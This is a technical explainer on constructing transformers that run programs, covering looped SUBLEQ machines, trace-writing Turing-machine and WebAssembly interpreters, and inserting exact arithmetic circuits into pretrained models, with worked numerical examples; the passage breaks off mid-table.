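These layer counts add up to ten. Giannou and colleagues give a total of nine, which follows if the subtraction shares one of its three layers with the previous step, as they suggest. The machine needs two heads because it fetches two operands at once.

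To subtract, the machine flips the bits of 3 (0011 becomes 1100), adds 1 to get 1101, which is −3, and adds that to 0111. The sum is 10100, and dropping the fifth bit leaves 0100, or 4. Adding binary numbers by hand means carrying from one bit to the next, which would take one layer per bit. The MLP avoids this by computing each bit independently. For bit $i$, it adds up the lowest $i$ bits of both numbers, and the result bit is 1 exactly when this sum $s$ lies in one of two ranges:

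$$2^{i-1} \le s \le 2^i - 1 \quad \text{or} \quad 3 \cdot 2^{i-1} \le s \le 2^{i+1} - 1$$

For the third bit of the example, the lowest three bits are 111 and 101, so $s = 7 + 5 = 12$. This falls in the second range, 12 to 15, so the bit is 1. Six ReLU units per bit are enough to test for both ranges.

The sign test uses the bits $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of the result, where $b_N$ is +1 for negative numbers:

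$$\text{flag} = \text{ReLU}(b_N) + \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - N - \sum_i b_i\Big)$$

The first term is 1 if the number is negative. The second is 1 only if all bits are −1, which means that the number is zero. The flag then selects between the next line's address $p_{\text{next}}$ and the jump address $p_c$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(p_{\text{next}} - \text{flag}) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(p_c - (1 - \text{flag})) - 1$$

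When the flag is 0, the second term vanishes because no coordinate of $p_c$ exceeds 1, and doubling what remains and subtracting 1 restores $p_{\text{next}}$. When the flag is 1, the first term vanishes instead and the same steps restore $p_c$, so the conditional jump is a choice between two vectors.

The whole run takes five passes:

| Pass | Line | Subtraction | Flag | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
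| 1 | 0 | b = 7 − 3 = 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | z = 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | b = 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | z = 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | b = 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | 2 |

From the sixth pass on, the machine executes the halt command and nothing changes, so extra passes do no harm.

*A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (2011) describes ordinary SUBLEQ, in which instructions and data share one memory and programs often rewrite their own instructions. Giannou and colleagues store instructions and data separately, then prove that this doesn't reduce what the machine can compute. They translate programs for a Minsky machine, a very simple universal computer that can only add 1 to a register, or subtract 1 and jump if the register is already zero. Each addition becomes one SUBLEQ instruction, and each subtraction becomes five. But the machine is universal only if its memory is unlimited.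 Any set of weights fixes the length of the addresses and numbers, so a large enough program needs a new and slightly wider transformer.

### Copying errors and rounding

So far the attention has been hard. With softmax, each copy also includes small amounts of the wrong columns. When the scratchpad looks up column 5 with the scores above, softmax gives 0.41 to column 5, 0.41 to the scratchpad and 0.18 to the other six columns together. Multiplying the scores by a large number, $\lambda$, again fixes this. Giannou and colleagues call $\lambda$ the temperature, although a higher $\lambda$ makes attention sharper, the reverse of the usual convention.

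They bound the error of one copying step by

$$G\,d\,n^3 e^{-\lambda}$$

where $G$ is the largest entry in the input matrix, $d$ is the number of rows and $n$ is the number of columns. For the example, with 37 rows, 8 columns and entries no larger than 1, $\lambda = 15$ keeps the error below 0.006. Because the error falls exponentially, longer runs are cheap to allow for. If errors simply add up over a million copying steps, each step must be a million times more accurate, which raises $\lambda$ by only about 14.

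The SUBLEQ machine does not even need this allowance, because its last layer rounds. Every entry should be −1, 0 or 1, and the layer applies the function

$$r(b) = \frac{\text{ReLU}(b+1-\epsilon) - \text{ReLU}(b+\epsilon) + \text{ReLU}(b-\epsilon) - \text{ReLU}(b-1+\epsilon)}{1 - 2\epsilon} - 1$$

This function is a staircase with flat steps at −1, 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an entry of 0.93 becomes exactly 1. The function removes errors smaller than $\epsilon$ at the end of each pass, so they don't accumulate. Larger errors can become permanent. For example, a 0 that has drifted to 0.6 becomes 0.625, and further rounding moves it towards 1.

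However, the machine rounds after the subtraction, and the adder gives the highest bit a weight of $2^{N-1}$, so errors in the operands grow before rounding can remove them. With 32-bit numbers, the error in each copied bit has to stay well below one in four billion, which adds about 22 to $\lambda$. An extra rounding layer before the subtraction would avoid this. Giannou and colleagues left implementing their constructions and measuring the errors to future work.

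### Larger instructions for linear algebra

SUBLEQ programs for anything numerical would be extremely long. Giannou and colleagues therefore generalise the instruction to one they call FLEQ, which replaces subtraction with a choice of functions:

$$\text{mem}[c] \leftarrow f_m(\text{mem}[a], \text{mem}[b]); \quad \text{if } \text{mem}[\text{flag}] \le 0 \text{ go to } p$$

The index $m$ selects one of several functions built into the weights, and the operands may be numbers, vectors or matrices. Each function has its own rows in the scratchpad. The machine copies the operands into the rows for function $m$, runs the function's layers and copies the result back to memory. The machine needs nine layers plus the number of layers in its deepest function. Transposing a matrix takes four layers, so machines that use it have thirteen. A calculator with addition, subtraction, multiplication, percentages,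 inverses and square roots has twelve layers because its deepest function takes three.

Multiplication, unlike copying, uses softmax where it is nearly linear. The attention scores are products of vectors, so they contain the entries of a matrix product, but softmax turns each score $x$ into a value proportional to $e^x$. If the builder first multiplies the scores by a tiny constant $c$, then $e^{cx}$ is close to $1 + cx$, and an MLP can recover $x$ approximately by subtracting 1 and dividing by $c$. For 3 × 2 with $c = 0.001$, the exponential is $e^{0.006} \approx 1.006018$, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.001 gives 6.018. A smaller $c$ makes the approximation more accurate but magnifies every other error by $1/c$.

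**Matrix inversion.** To invert a matrix $A$, the program repeats Newton's method:

$$X \leftarrow X(2I - AX)$$

If $A$ is just the number 4, its inverse is 0.25. Starting from 0.1, the method's first four steps give 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The published program uses six instructions per step, two of them to count steps and jump back. Each instruction takes one pass through the transformer's 13 layers, so four steps take 24 passes, or 312 layers in sequence.

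The power iteration program repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It then scales the vector to length 1, using another Newton iteration to compute the inverse square root.

**Gradient descent.** The third program trains a model, whose weights are simply numbers in the machine's memory. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. For a linear model, each step takes a data point $x$ with label $y$ and makes the update

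$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $x = 2$, $y = 6$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 0, the first two steps give 1.2 and 1.92, on the way to 3. To move on to the next data point, the program adds 1 to the addresses inside its own commands, so FLEQ programs do rewrite themselves. Giannou and colleagues also write a version that trains a network with one hidden layer by backpropagation, again with thirteen layers.

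These machines cannot round their numbers as the SUBLEQ machine does, because a value such as 0.93 may be correct. Their errors accumulate, so the builder must make each operation accurate enough for the planned number of steps. Functions such as the inverse need many heads to be accurate, because the machine approximates them by adding up S-shaped curves, one per head. For the inverse, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of heads, so halving it takes about four times as many heads.

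### Later machines

A shallower SUBLEQ machine is possible. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a RASP-like language with loops and used it to compile a SUBLEQ interpreter that needs three layers per instruction and five heads. The interpreter has no scratchpad. Every column keeps its own copy of the program counter and works through the same instruction. The column whose address matches $b$ changes its own number, so writing needs no attention. Commands and data share one memory, as in ordinary SUBLEQ.

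Shaw and colleagues' model needs a much larger MLP than Giannou and colleagues' because the compiler turns the arithmetic into a list of rules for particular values. The number of hidden units grows with the cube of the number of values a cell can hold, so it is about 4,000 for 4-bit numbers and about 280 trillion for 16-bit numbers. Giannou and colleagues' MLP grows only with the number of bits. However, Shaw and colleagues did run their compiled models and checked them on simple SUBLEQ programs.

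Attention is not essential either. In *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers*, Liang, Sha and colleagues (2024) execute SUBLEQ with 23 plain ReLU layers in a loop. The network holds the registers, memory and program in one vector. Reading or writing a bit takes two layers, adding two bits takes six, and a conditional jump takes four. The network handles one bit at a time, so reading a 32-bit number takes 32 rounds of the loop and adding two 32-bit numbers takes 64.

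Liang and colleagues' comparison with the looped transformer is too favourable to their own network. They present it as more efficient because the computation per pass grows with $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$, but Giannou and colleagues had already pointed out that only the scratchpad needs to attend to all columns, which makes the looped transformer's computation per pass proportional to $n$. The ReLU network also needs many more rounds per instruction, and its layers are as wide as the entire memory. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) constructs a SUBLEQ computer from an even simpler network of threshold units that are either on or off, with a separate network for each word length.

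Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, address a different limitation. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. If the input lists the edges, it may grow with the square of the number of nodes, and if each node's vector lists its neighbours, the vectors grow with the graph. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis keep the graph out of the input. They store it in an adjacency matrix $A$, whose entries are the lengths of the edges, and add attention heads that multiply by this matrix:

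$$A \cdot \text{hardmax}(\text{scores}) \cdot \text{values}$$

The attention picks out a node, and the multiplication fetches its edges to all other nodes at once.

One of their machines runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly visiting the nearest unvisited node and checking whether a route through it is shorter than the best one known. Suppose the best known route to B has length 9, the current node C is 4 from the start, and the edge from C to B has length 2. The new route has length 6. To compare the two, an MLP computes

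$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(9 - 6) - \text{ReLU}(9 - 6 - \epsilon)}{\epsilon} = 1$$

and the machine replaces 9 with 6. All nodes make this comparison in parallel. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build similar machines for breadth-first search, depth-first search and finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another), as well as a single machine that can run several of these algorithms.

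The number of weights does not grow with the graph, so the same transformer works on graphs of any size, up to the limit set by numerical precision. Each node's address is a point on a circle, which always takes two numbers. If a thousand nodes are evenly spaced, a matching address scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.99998. Binary addresses keep the gap between scores at 2 but need more coordinates as the input grows. Giannou and colleagues note that they could avoid the logarithmic growth of their vectors by storing addresses at higher precision.

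### How much the loop and the input format contribute

The transformer needs a prepared input and a loop to run a whole program. Without the loop, its nine layers execute exactly one instruction. Plain ReLU layers and threshold units also become general-purpose computers when looped, so the universality comes from repeating any step that can read, change and test a memory, not from attention. The loop only copies the output back to the input, while the network determines which command comes next. In the example, the first and fifth passes both execute line 0, but the network selects a different next command each time.

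Attention reduces the number of weights needed because it applies the same ones to every column. Doubling the memory adds one bit to each address, whereas in the ReLU network every bit of memory has its own place in the weight matrices.

The input format deserves more suspicion, because someone free to prepare the input in any way could write the answer into it. Giannou and colleagues' format doesn't allow that, since it only translates numbers and addresses into binary, and the values 4, 1 and −2 appear nowhere in the initial matrix. But the transformer doesn't have to work out the program's structure, because the commands arrive already split into three addresses, each kind of data has its own rows, and a special bit marks the scratchpad. In the graph machines, the edges are wired directly into the attention heads. A language model given "subtract 3 from b until it is no longer positive"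 would have to produce such a representation from its trained embeddings before any machine of this kind could start. Giannou and colleagues list translation from natural language as an open problem.

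## Building a transformer that runs a program by writing out its trace

A model that writes out a trace uses its text as a log, because it cannot overwrite a memory cell as the looped machine does. To change a cell, it appends the cell's address and new value. To read a cell, an attention head attends to the latest entry with that address. In the subtraction program, the entries for b are 7, 4, 1 and −2, so a read at the end of the run has to return −2.

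### Turing machines and unlimited precision

Pérez and colleagues used this idea in 2019, and again in a fuller proof in 2021, to show that a transformer can run any Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves at most one cell, according to a finite table of rules. A system is Turing complete if it can run every such machine.

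The transformer carries out one step of the machine each time it produces an output, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The output doesn't contain the tape or the position of the head, so the next step has to work both out from the record. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use the example of a machine that replaces "ab" with "cb", running on the input "aab". One way to do this is to walk right as far as the b, step back and write a c:

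| Step | Head at cell | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | a | a | right |
| 3 | 2 | b | b | left |
| 4 | 1 | a | c | stays |

Before step 4, one attention head sums the earlier moves, +1, +1 and −1, to get the machine's position, cell 1. A second head attends to the last step at which the machine was there, step 2, and copies the symbol from that step. If the machine has never visited a cell, the symbol comes from the input.

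Attention averages instead of adding, so the first attention head actually returns 1/3. After a million steps, the transformer has to tell apart neighbouring cells whose averages differ by only one millionth. The number of bits this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Since a Turing machine may run for any number of steps, the proof needs unlimited precision, whereas real models store their activations in 16 bits, or sometimes 8. The proof also needs hard attention.

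The construction is also slow, because a Turing machine's head moves only one cell per step. According to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, a program that takes an ordinary computer $t$ steps can take around $t^2$ tokens this way.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta presented a trace-writing transformer that works more like a real computer. It executes WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which programmers can compile C and C++ (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). Like the SUBLEQ machine, it reads its program from the input.

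The published code listing defines an ordinary PyTorch transformer with 7 layers and a residual stream of 36 dimensions. Each layer has 18 attention heads, so each head's queries and keys have only two dimensions. The dimensions in the listing imply about 63,500 weights, not counting the tables that translate tokens to and from vectors.

WebAssembly instructions take their operands from the top of a stack and put their results back there. To add 3 and 5, a program puts both numbers on the stack and then calls the add instruction. The transformer writes this trace:

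| Instruction | Tokens in the trace | Change in stack depth | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | the four bytes of 3, a closing token | +1 | 1 |
| Put 5 on the stack | the four bytes of 5, a closing token | +1 | 2 |
| Add | the four bytes of 8, a closing token | −1 | 1 |

It then outputs the 8 and halts. A 32-bit number takes four one-byte tokens, and the closing token makes five, the most any instruction needs.

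The closing token records the change in stack depth, and an attention head recovers the depth from these changes. The head has identical keys at every position, so it averages over the whole trace. After the three instructions above, the changes add up to 1 and the trace has 15 tokens, so the average is 1/15. Multiplying by 15 gives a depth of 1. The MLP in Percepta's listing can do this because it multiplies one half of its hidden units by the other half, whereas a plain ReLU MLP cannot multiply two variables exactly. The machine tracks the instruction pointer (its program counter) and the depth of nested function calls in the same way, as running sums of changes.

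Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU. At 30,000 tokens per second, a million tokens take 33 seconds and a million five-token instructions take nearly three minutes, so the post's claim of millions of steps in seconds seems exaggerated.

In the main demonstration, the transformer executes a compiled Sudoku solver and, according to Tzamos, gets every puzzle right on benchmarks where learned methods fail. It solves a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, enough time for about 5.4 million tokens at the reported speed. The solver can revise a guess by appending a new value for the same cell. This is a good answer to researchers who have argued that models that write one token at a time are unsuited to such puzzles because they cannot take back an early mistake. But the accuracy comes from the solver, which would get the same puzzles right on any computer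 that ran it correctly.

### Looking up an address with two numbers

Stack and memory reads both require a head to find a particular address. Percepta's machine gives address $j$ the key $(2j, -j^2)$ and looks up address $i$ with the query $(i, 1)$. The score is

$$(i, 1)\cdot(2j, -j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

which is largest when $j = i$. For the query $(3, 1)$, the scores are:

| Address $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
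|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) |
| Score | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The correct address always scores highest, but only by 1. With softmax, address 3 would receive a weight of about 0.48 and its two neighbours about 0.23 each, so the head would return a mixture. The construction therefore uses hard attention. The published listing calls PyTorch's standard attention module, which computes softmax, so it matches the construction only if the model's weights scale up the scores enough that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the correct address.

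The formula also doesn't distinguish old entries from new ones. All four entries for b have the same address and so the same key, and the hard attention that Tzamos describes averages ties. A lookup of b would return the average of 7, 4, 1 and −2, which is 2.5. One way to favour the newest entry is to add a small bonus to the key's second coordinate that grows along the trace. If b is at address 4 and the bonus rises by 0.01 per entry, the four entries score 16.01, 16.02, 16.03 and 16.04, so the lookup returns −2. The bonus has to stay below 1, or a recent entry at address 5 could outscore an old one at address 4. Alternatively, the software that stores the keys could drop an old entry whenever a new one arrives with the same key, although the software would then do part of the memory's work.

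Rounding limits the size of the memory. The correct address always outscores its neighbours by 1, but the scores grow with the square of the address. At address 4,097, the correct score is 16,785,409 and both neighbours score 16,785,408. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 4,096 squared, but only even ones just above that. The correct score therefore rounds to the same value as its neighbours, and the head averages all three cells. A bonus for newer entries runs out of precision at much smaller addresses. At address 1,000, representable scores are 0.0625 apart, so a bonus below 1 can rank only about 16 entries. With 64-bit numbers, neighbouring addresses stay distinct up to about 95 million.

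The SUBLEQ machine's binary addresses avoid this problem, but they need one coordinate per bit. Percepta uses two-dimensional keys for speed, so its heads have only two coordinates.

### Finding the best key without scoring them all

When a transformer generates text, each attention head normally compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The work per token therefore grows linearly with the trace's length, and the total work grows quadratically. A trace of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons per head.

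Percepta's decoder uses geometry to find the highest-scoring key without scoring most of the others. Each key is a point in the plane and the query is a direction, so the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band around all the points would follow. The corners have a fixed order along the outline, and their scores rise up to the highest-scoring corner and fall after it. A search can therefore compare a middle corner with the next one and discard the half that cannot contain the highest-scoring corner.

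With Percepta's keys, moving from address $j$ to $j+1$ changes the score by $2i - 2j - 1$, which is positive when $j$ is below the target address $i$ and negative otherwise. For the query $(3, 1)$, addresses 3 and 4 score 9 and 8, so the highest-scoring address is 3 or lower. Addresses 2 and 3 score 8 and 9, so it is 3. A binary search over a million addresses takes about 20 such comparisons. As the transformer generates tokens, the decoder adds their keys to the hull.

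The hull excludes very little here because the points $(2j, -j^2)$ all lie on a parabola, which makes every distinct address a corner. The speedup comes from the way the scores rise and fall. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reaches the same conclusion after rebuilding the machine. The rebuilt search was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries.

The speed-up depends on hard attention, because softmax needs the scores of all the keys. Tzamos suggests an approximation that finds the $k$ highest-scoring keys and applies softmax only to those. A decoder that keeps nested hulls could do this in time proportional to $k + \log n$ for $n$ tokens. The method also extends to three-dimensional heads, but is less efficient in higher dimensions.

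### Compiled weights and independent rebuilds

The post is ambiguous about whether Percepta trained the interpreter or computed its weights. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but his next sentence mentions the compilation machinery that generated the weights. *Loom*, which describes a different, looped machine, lists Percepta's weights as "Constructed or trained, unspecified".

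Percepta's interpreter is almost certainly a hand-built transformer. Percepta later released its code in a repository, transformer-vm, with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". An unfinished third-party translation of the code, *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to do. The port starts from a graph of the machine's operations and still lacks a scheduler and a module for the weights. These steps are much the same as those Tracr uses to compile a RASP program. Percepta's follow-up post is also titled "Constructing an LLM-Computer", according to the news aggregator page PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*.

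The rebuild by austegard.com appeared before its makers had access to any of Percepta's code. The article says that an AI system wrote both the code and the article under the direction of a software architect, and that neither had a background in machine learning research. They computed the weights for a stack machine with 12 instructions. Their model has the same width and two-dimensional heads as Percepta's, but it uses only 5 of the 18 heads and 964 parameters. On test programs including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token. This supports Percepta's claim that the lookups and running sums are enough for a working machine, at least for small programs.

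They also tried to train such a transformer, which Percepta had not claimed to do. The best version produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. It learned to fetch both operands from the stack but could not reliably add them while also choosing between instructions. This was a single informal attempt, and a larger model or more training might have improved the result.

A later version of oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* has 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly, and its fastest implementation reportedly runs at 67 to 126 million steps per second. At 100 million steps per second, each step takes 10 nanoseconds, or a few dozen processor cycles. That leaves little time for multiplying weight matrices and searching a long memory, so the speed is probably that of a specialised program that follows the same logic, not a transformer making full passes. Another project, eastlondoner's *WASM Interpreter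 Transformer*, is a hand-compiled transformer that executes WebAssembly through real forward passes.

### Why not use an ordinary computer?

Language models can already write a program and hand it to an ordinary interpreter. At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens per second is 6,000 instructions per second, whereas an ordinary processor executes billions. Programmers raised this in the Hacker News thread *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026). Some complained that the post gave too few details and didn't say whether anyone had trained the model. Others argued that a comparison with a standard transformer that writes the same long trace favours Percepta, and that the fair comparison is with a model that writes code for an interpreter to run.

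Tzamos replies in the post that a model calling a tool receives only an answer, whereas here every intermediate step appears in the trace. But an ordinary interpreter can also print each step, and a model could read that record.

austegard.com gives a different reason. If the computation happens inside the network, training could send error signals back through it and adjust the parts of the model that prepare its inputs. Hard attention gets in the way of this. Changing the query in the earlier example from $(3, 1)$ to $(3.1, 1)$ leaves address 3 in the lead, by 9.6 to 8.8, and the head returns exactly the same value. Training learns from the effects of small changes, and a small change to the address has no effect. Choosing the most likely token at each step causes the same difficulty. Softmax would restore some of the signal, but it would also blur the lookup and require a slower search.

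A reader in the thread that u1hcw9nx opened gave a more promising reply, which focused more on the interpreter's attention than on the interpreter itself. The reader suggested that a model might use two-dimensional attention, which needs less computation, for long mechanical stretches of text and ordinary attention for the rest. Tzamos also proposes such hybrids, as well as using a fast model to draft text that a slower one checks. Their value depends on how capable large models with two-dimensional heads become through training, which Tzamos leaves open. Percepta's transformer contains no language model that could write its programs, and connecting it to a pretrained model is a separate problem.

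### How many tokens a computer's step needs

Percepta's limit of five tokens assumes 32-bit numbers. A program that runs longer can use more memory, so it needs longer addresses. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* gives the number of tokens needed in the general case, using a model of computation called the Word RAM. In this model, as on an ordinary computer, one step can read or write any memory cell, or do arithmetic on a word of $w$ bits. For an input of length $n$ and a run of $t$ steps, $w$ is proportional to $\log(n+t)$, which is just long enough to address every cell the program might use.

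Each step takes a number of tokens proportional to $w$, or to $w^2$ if the program multiplies, divides or takes remainders. Growth proportional to $w$ is the best possible, apart from a constant factor, because writing a $w$-bit word with a fixed set of symbols takes that many tokens. Percepta's bytes reduce the constant, but the number of tokens still grows in proportion to $w$.

An ordinary computer sorts a million items in roughly 20 million steps, using words of about 25 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the transformer writes 500 million tokens to do the same sort. Simulating the computer through a Turing machine instead could take up to 400 trillion tokens.

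The construction logs every write as a marker, followed by the address and the value in bits. One attention step finds the rightmost entry with the matching address, and a second copies the value, which is always the same distance from the address. The program counter and the registers are also memory cells, at reserved addresses. At each token, the transformer looks up the program counter, finds the current line, fetches its operands and executes it. An MLP contains the lines of the program, unlike in Percepta's interpreter, so each program has its own transformer (although that program could itself be an interpreter).

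The attention breaks ties in favor of the last position, so newer log entries need no bonus. However, the residual stream needs width proportional to $w^2$, so a sufficiently long run requires a new, wider transformer. Two other versions keep the width fixed, one by feeding vectors instead of tokens back into the model and the other by adding a recurrent layer. Both achieve similar token counts, but they need precision that grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

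The fixed-width versions represent a number $v$ by four coordinates, a method that Merrill and Sabharwal introduced in 2024:

$$\phi(v) = \frac{(v, 1, -v, -1)}{\sqrt{2v^2+2}}$$

Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The gap below 1 shrinks quickly as the numbers grow. It is about 0.00006 for 9 and 10, and about 0.00000003 for 64 and 65, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish the product from 1. The theorem holds because it allows more precision for longer runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lookup would fail at about address 65, while Percepta's runs out of precision near address 4,096.

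### Softmax with 16-bit numbers

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid unlimited precision and hard attention by using more coordinates. Every entry in their residual stream is −1, 0 or 1, and positions are written in binary, so the gap between right and wrong attention scores does not collapse as the trace grows. They first build a transformer with hard attention, then scale up the queries and keys until softmax with rounding produces the same tokens. In earlier constructions, the scaling factor would need to grow as a power of the trace length, whereas in theirs the largest weight grows more slowly than the logarithm of the permitted number of steps.

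The transformer simulates a Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's steps plus its input length. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, and its number of weights grows with the cube of that logarithm. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They also wrote a compiler that turns a Turing machine into a PyTorch transformer, and checked it on random Turing machines.

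As with the SUBLEQ machine, someone has to choose the limit in advance, and a longer run needs a larger transformer. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction in which a single fixed softmax transformer can simulate a Turing machine for any number of steps. It uses exponentially many tokens, and its precision has to grow in proportion to the running time.

The log is wasteful when a program runs for a long time but uses little memory. Repeatedly subtracting 3 from 7,000 takes thousands of steps, yet only three memory cells matter at any moment. Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse models that stop from time to time, write a summary of the current state and continue from the summary alone. The context then grows with the Turing machine's memory use instead of its running time, and so does the limit that determines the transformer's size.

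To test what this predicts for trained models, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a depth-first search on Sudokus. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the entire trace failed once it passed a certain length. Making the full-trace models larger helped with longer traces, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits their theory, in which longer traces need larger models, better than the earlier theory, in which they need more precision. The evidence comes from only one task, and Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their theorems still overestimate what training can achieve. For instance, the theorems cover finite automata, which are simpler than Turing machines, but transformers are hard to train even on those.

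## Installing an exact machine in a pretrained language model

The machines described so far contain only the program or interpreter that someone built into them, so they can't hold a conversation. A developer who wants a language model that also calculates exactly can't just copy a compiled circuit into its weights, because pretrained models have different layers from those in most constructions and no empty space for the circuit. In late 2026 several developers published ways around these problems.

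### Why a compiled circuit doesn't fit

Normalisation is the worst of the obstacles listed in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026). Before each attention layer and MLP, most current language models apply RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its entries. That divisor depends on every coordinate, including those used for language. A circuit that stores 12 in one coordinate therefore reads back $12\lambda$, where $\lambda$ varies across tokens and layers, by a factor of more than 250 according to Sah. A circuit that adds by columns has to test whether a column's total is at least 10, and it can't do this reliably if 12 may arrive as 0.12.

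The MLPs also lack bias terms. The subtraction layer at the start used a bias to compute $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and Tracr reserves a coordinate that always holds 1 to supply biases. After normalisation, that coordinate would hold $\lambda$ instead.

Attention poses a different problem because hand-built heads usually find a position by an address stored in its vector, whereas many current models encode positions by rotation (RoPE). RoPE turns each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens through a sum of cosines that the builder can only partly control.

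Finally, the pretrained model uses every direction of its residual stream. Sah tried clearing the directions with the least variation in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and putting the circuit there. This gave correct answers to 97.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems but ruined the language model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743.

### Sah's way around the obstacles

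Sah leaves the original coordinates alone and adds new ones for the circuit. Granite's residual stream has 2,560 coordinates, and the circuit adds 1,140. The original weights don't use the new coordinates, but RMSNorm now averages over 3,700 entries instead of 2,560. If the circuit's values are small, this makes every normalised value in the original coordinates too large by a factor of $\sqrt{3700/2560}$, about 1.2. Sah scales the pretrained normalisation weights down by the same factor. Without this correction, scores on a test of science questions fell by 19 percentage points for Granite and 54 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

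To cancel the unknown scale, the circuit carries a reference value of 1 next to each number. Normalisation turns 12 and 1 into $12\lambda$ and $\lambda$, whose ratio is still 12. The reference also replaces the missing bias, because the circuit can compare $12\lambda$ with 9.5 times the reference.

The MLP still has to divide one value by the other, and it can only multiply. In both models it is a gated layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a smooth version of ReLU called SiLU. Sah gets division out of this by adding up many units whose gates have scales $e^{k\Delta}$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis:

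$$\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \text{SiLU}(-e^{k\Delta}r)\,(-e^{k\Delta}v) \;\approx\; \frac{v}{r}$$

Here $v$ and $r$ are the number and the reference after normalisation. With Sah's spacing of $\Delta = 0.55$ and $r = 1$, the units for $k=1$ and $k=2$ contribute most. If normalisation shrinks $v$ and $r$ to about a ninth of those values, the units for $k=5$ and $k=6$ contribute exactly what the units for $k=1$ and $k=2$ did before, and the total stays the same. The spacing causes a relative error below seven millionths, provided the row of units is long enough to cover the range of scales.

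A threshold needs two such layers. Sah proves that a single gated layer without biases can't output 1 for every number above a threshold regardless of scale. When the input shrinks tenfold, both factors in each unit shrink, so the upper limit on the layer's output falls a hundredfold, and at small enough scales the output must approach zero. One layer might be enough over a limited range of scales, but only with very large weights. Sah's first layer therefore produces a positive amount if the column total is above 9.5 and almost nothing if it is below. The second layer divides that amount by itself, which gives 1 whatever its size.

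An attention head's softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head needs a position to attend to even when it has nothing to fetch. In Granite, the usual positive weights on the cosines give tokens at the wrong distance at least 61 per cent of the top score, so some attention goes to them. Sah makes some of the cosine weights negative, so that the score is 1 at the intended distance and at most −0.355 at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens. A token that is not part of a calculation has a key of zero and so scores 0. If the head has no number to fetch, it attends to its own position, because the score of 0 there is higher than the negative scores elsewhere. The value there is also zero, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. When there is a number to fetch, the head copies it together with its reference, and the ratio of the two removes the scale of the token they came from.

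Qwen has ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at each token. Sah sets the new heads in these layers to discard their memory immediately, which leaves only a short filter that can shift values by up to three positions. Chaining these shifts extends the reach to nine positions.

### How well the arithmetic works

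The compiled circuits add, subtract and multiply signed whole numbers of up to six digits, though the combined size of the factors in a multiplication is limited. They run in the same layers as the language model and produce the answer without writing out a trace. They use 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06 per cent of either model.

Sah tested both on 1,200 problems and checked for damage on standard question sets. The table gives percentages correct.

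| Test | Granite before | Granite after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1,200 problems | 15.7 | 97.1 | 47.3 | 99.5 |
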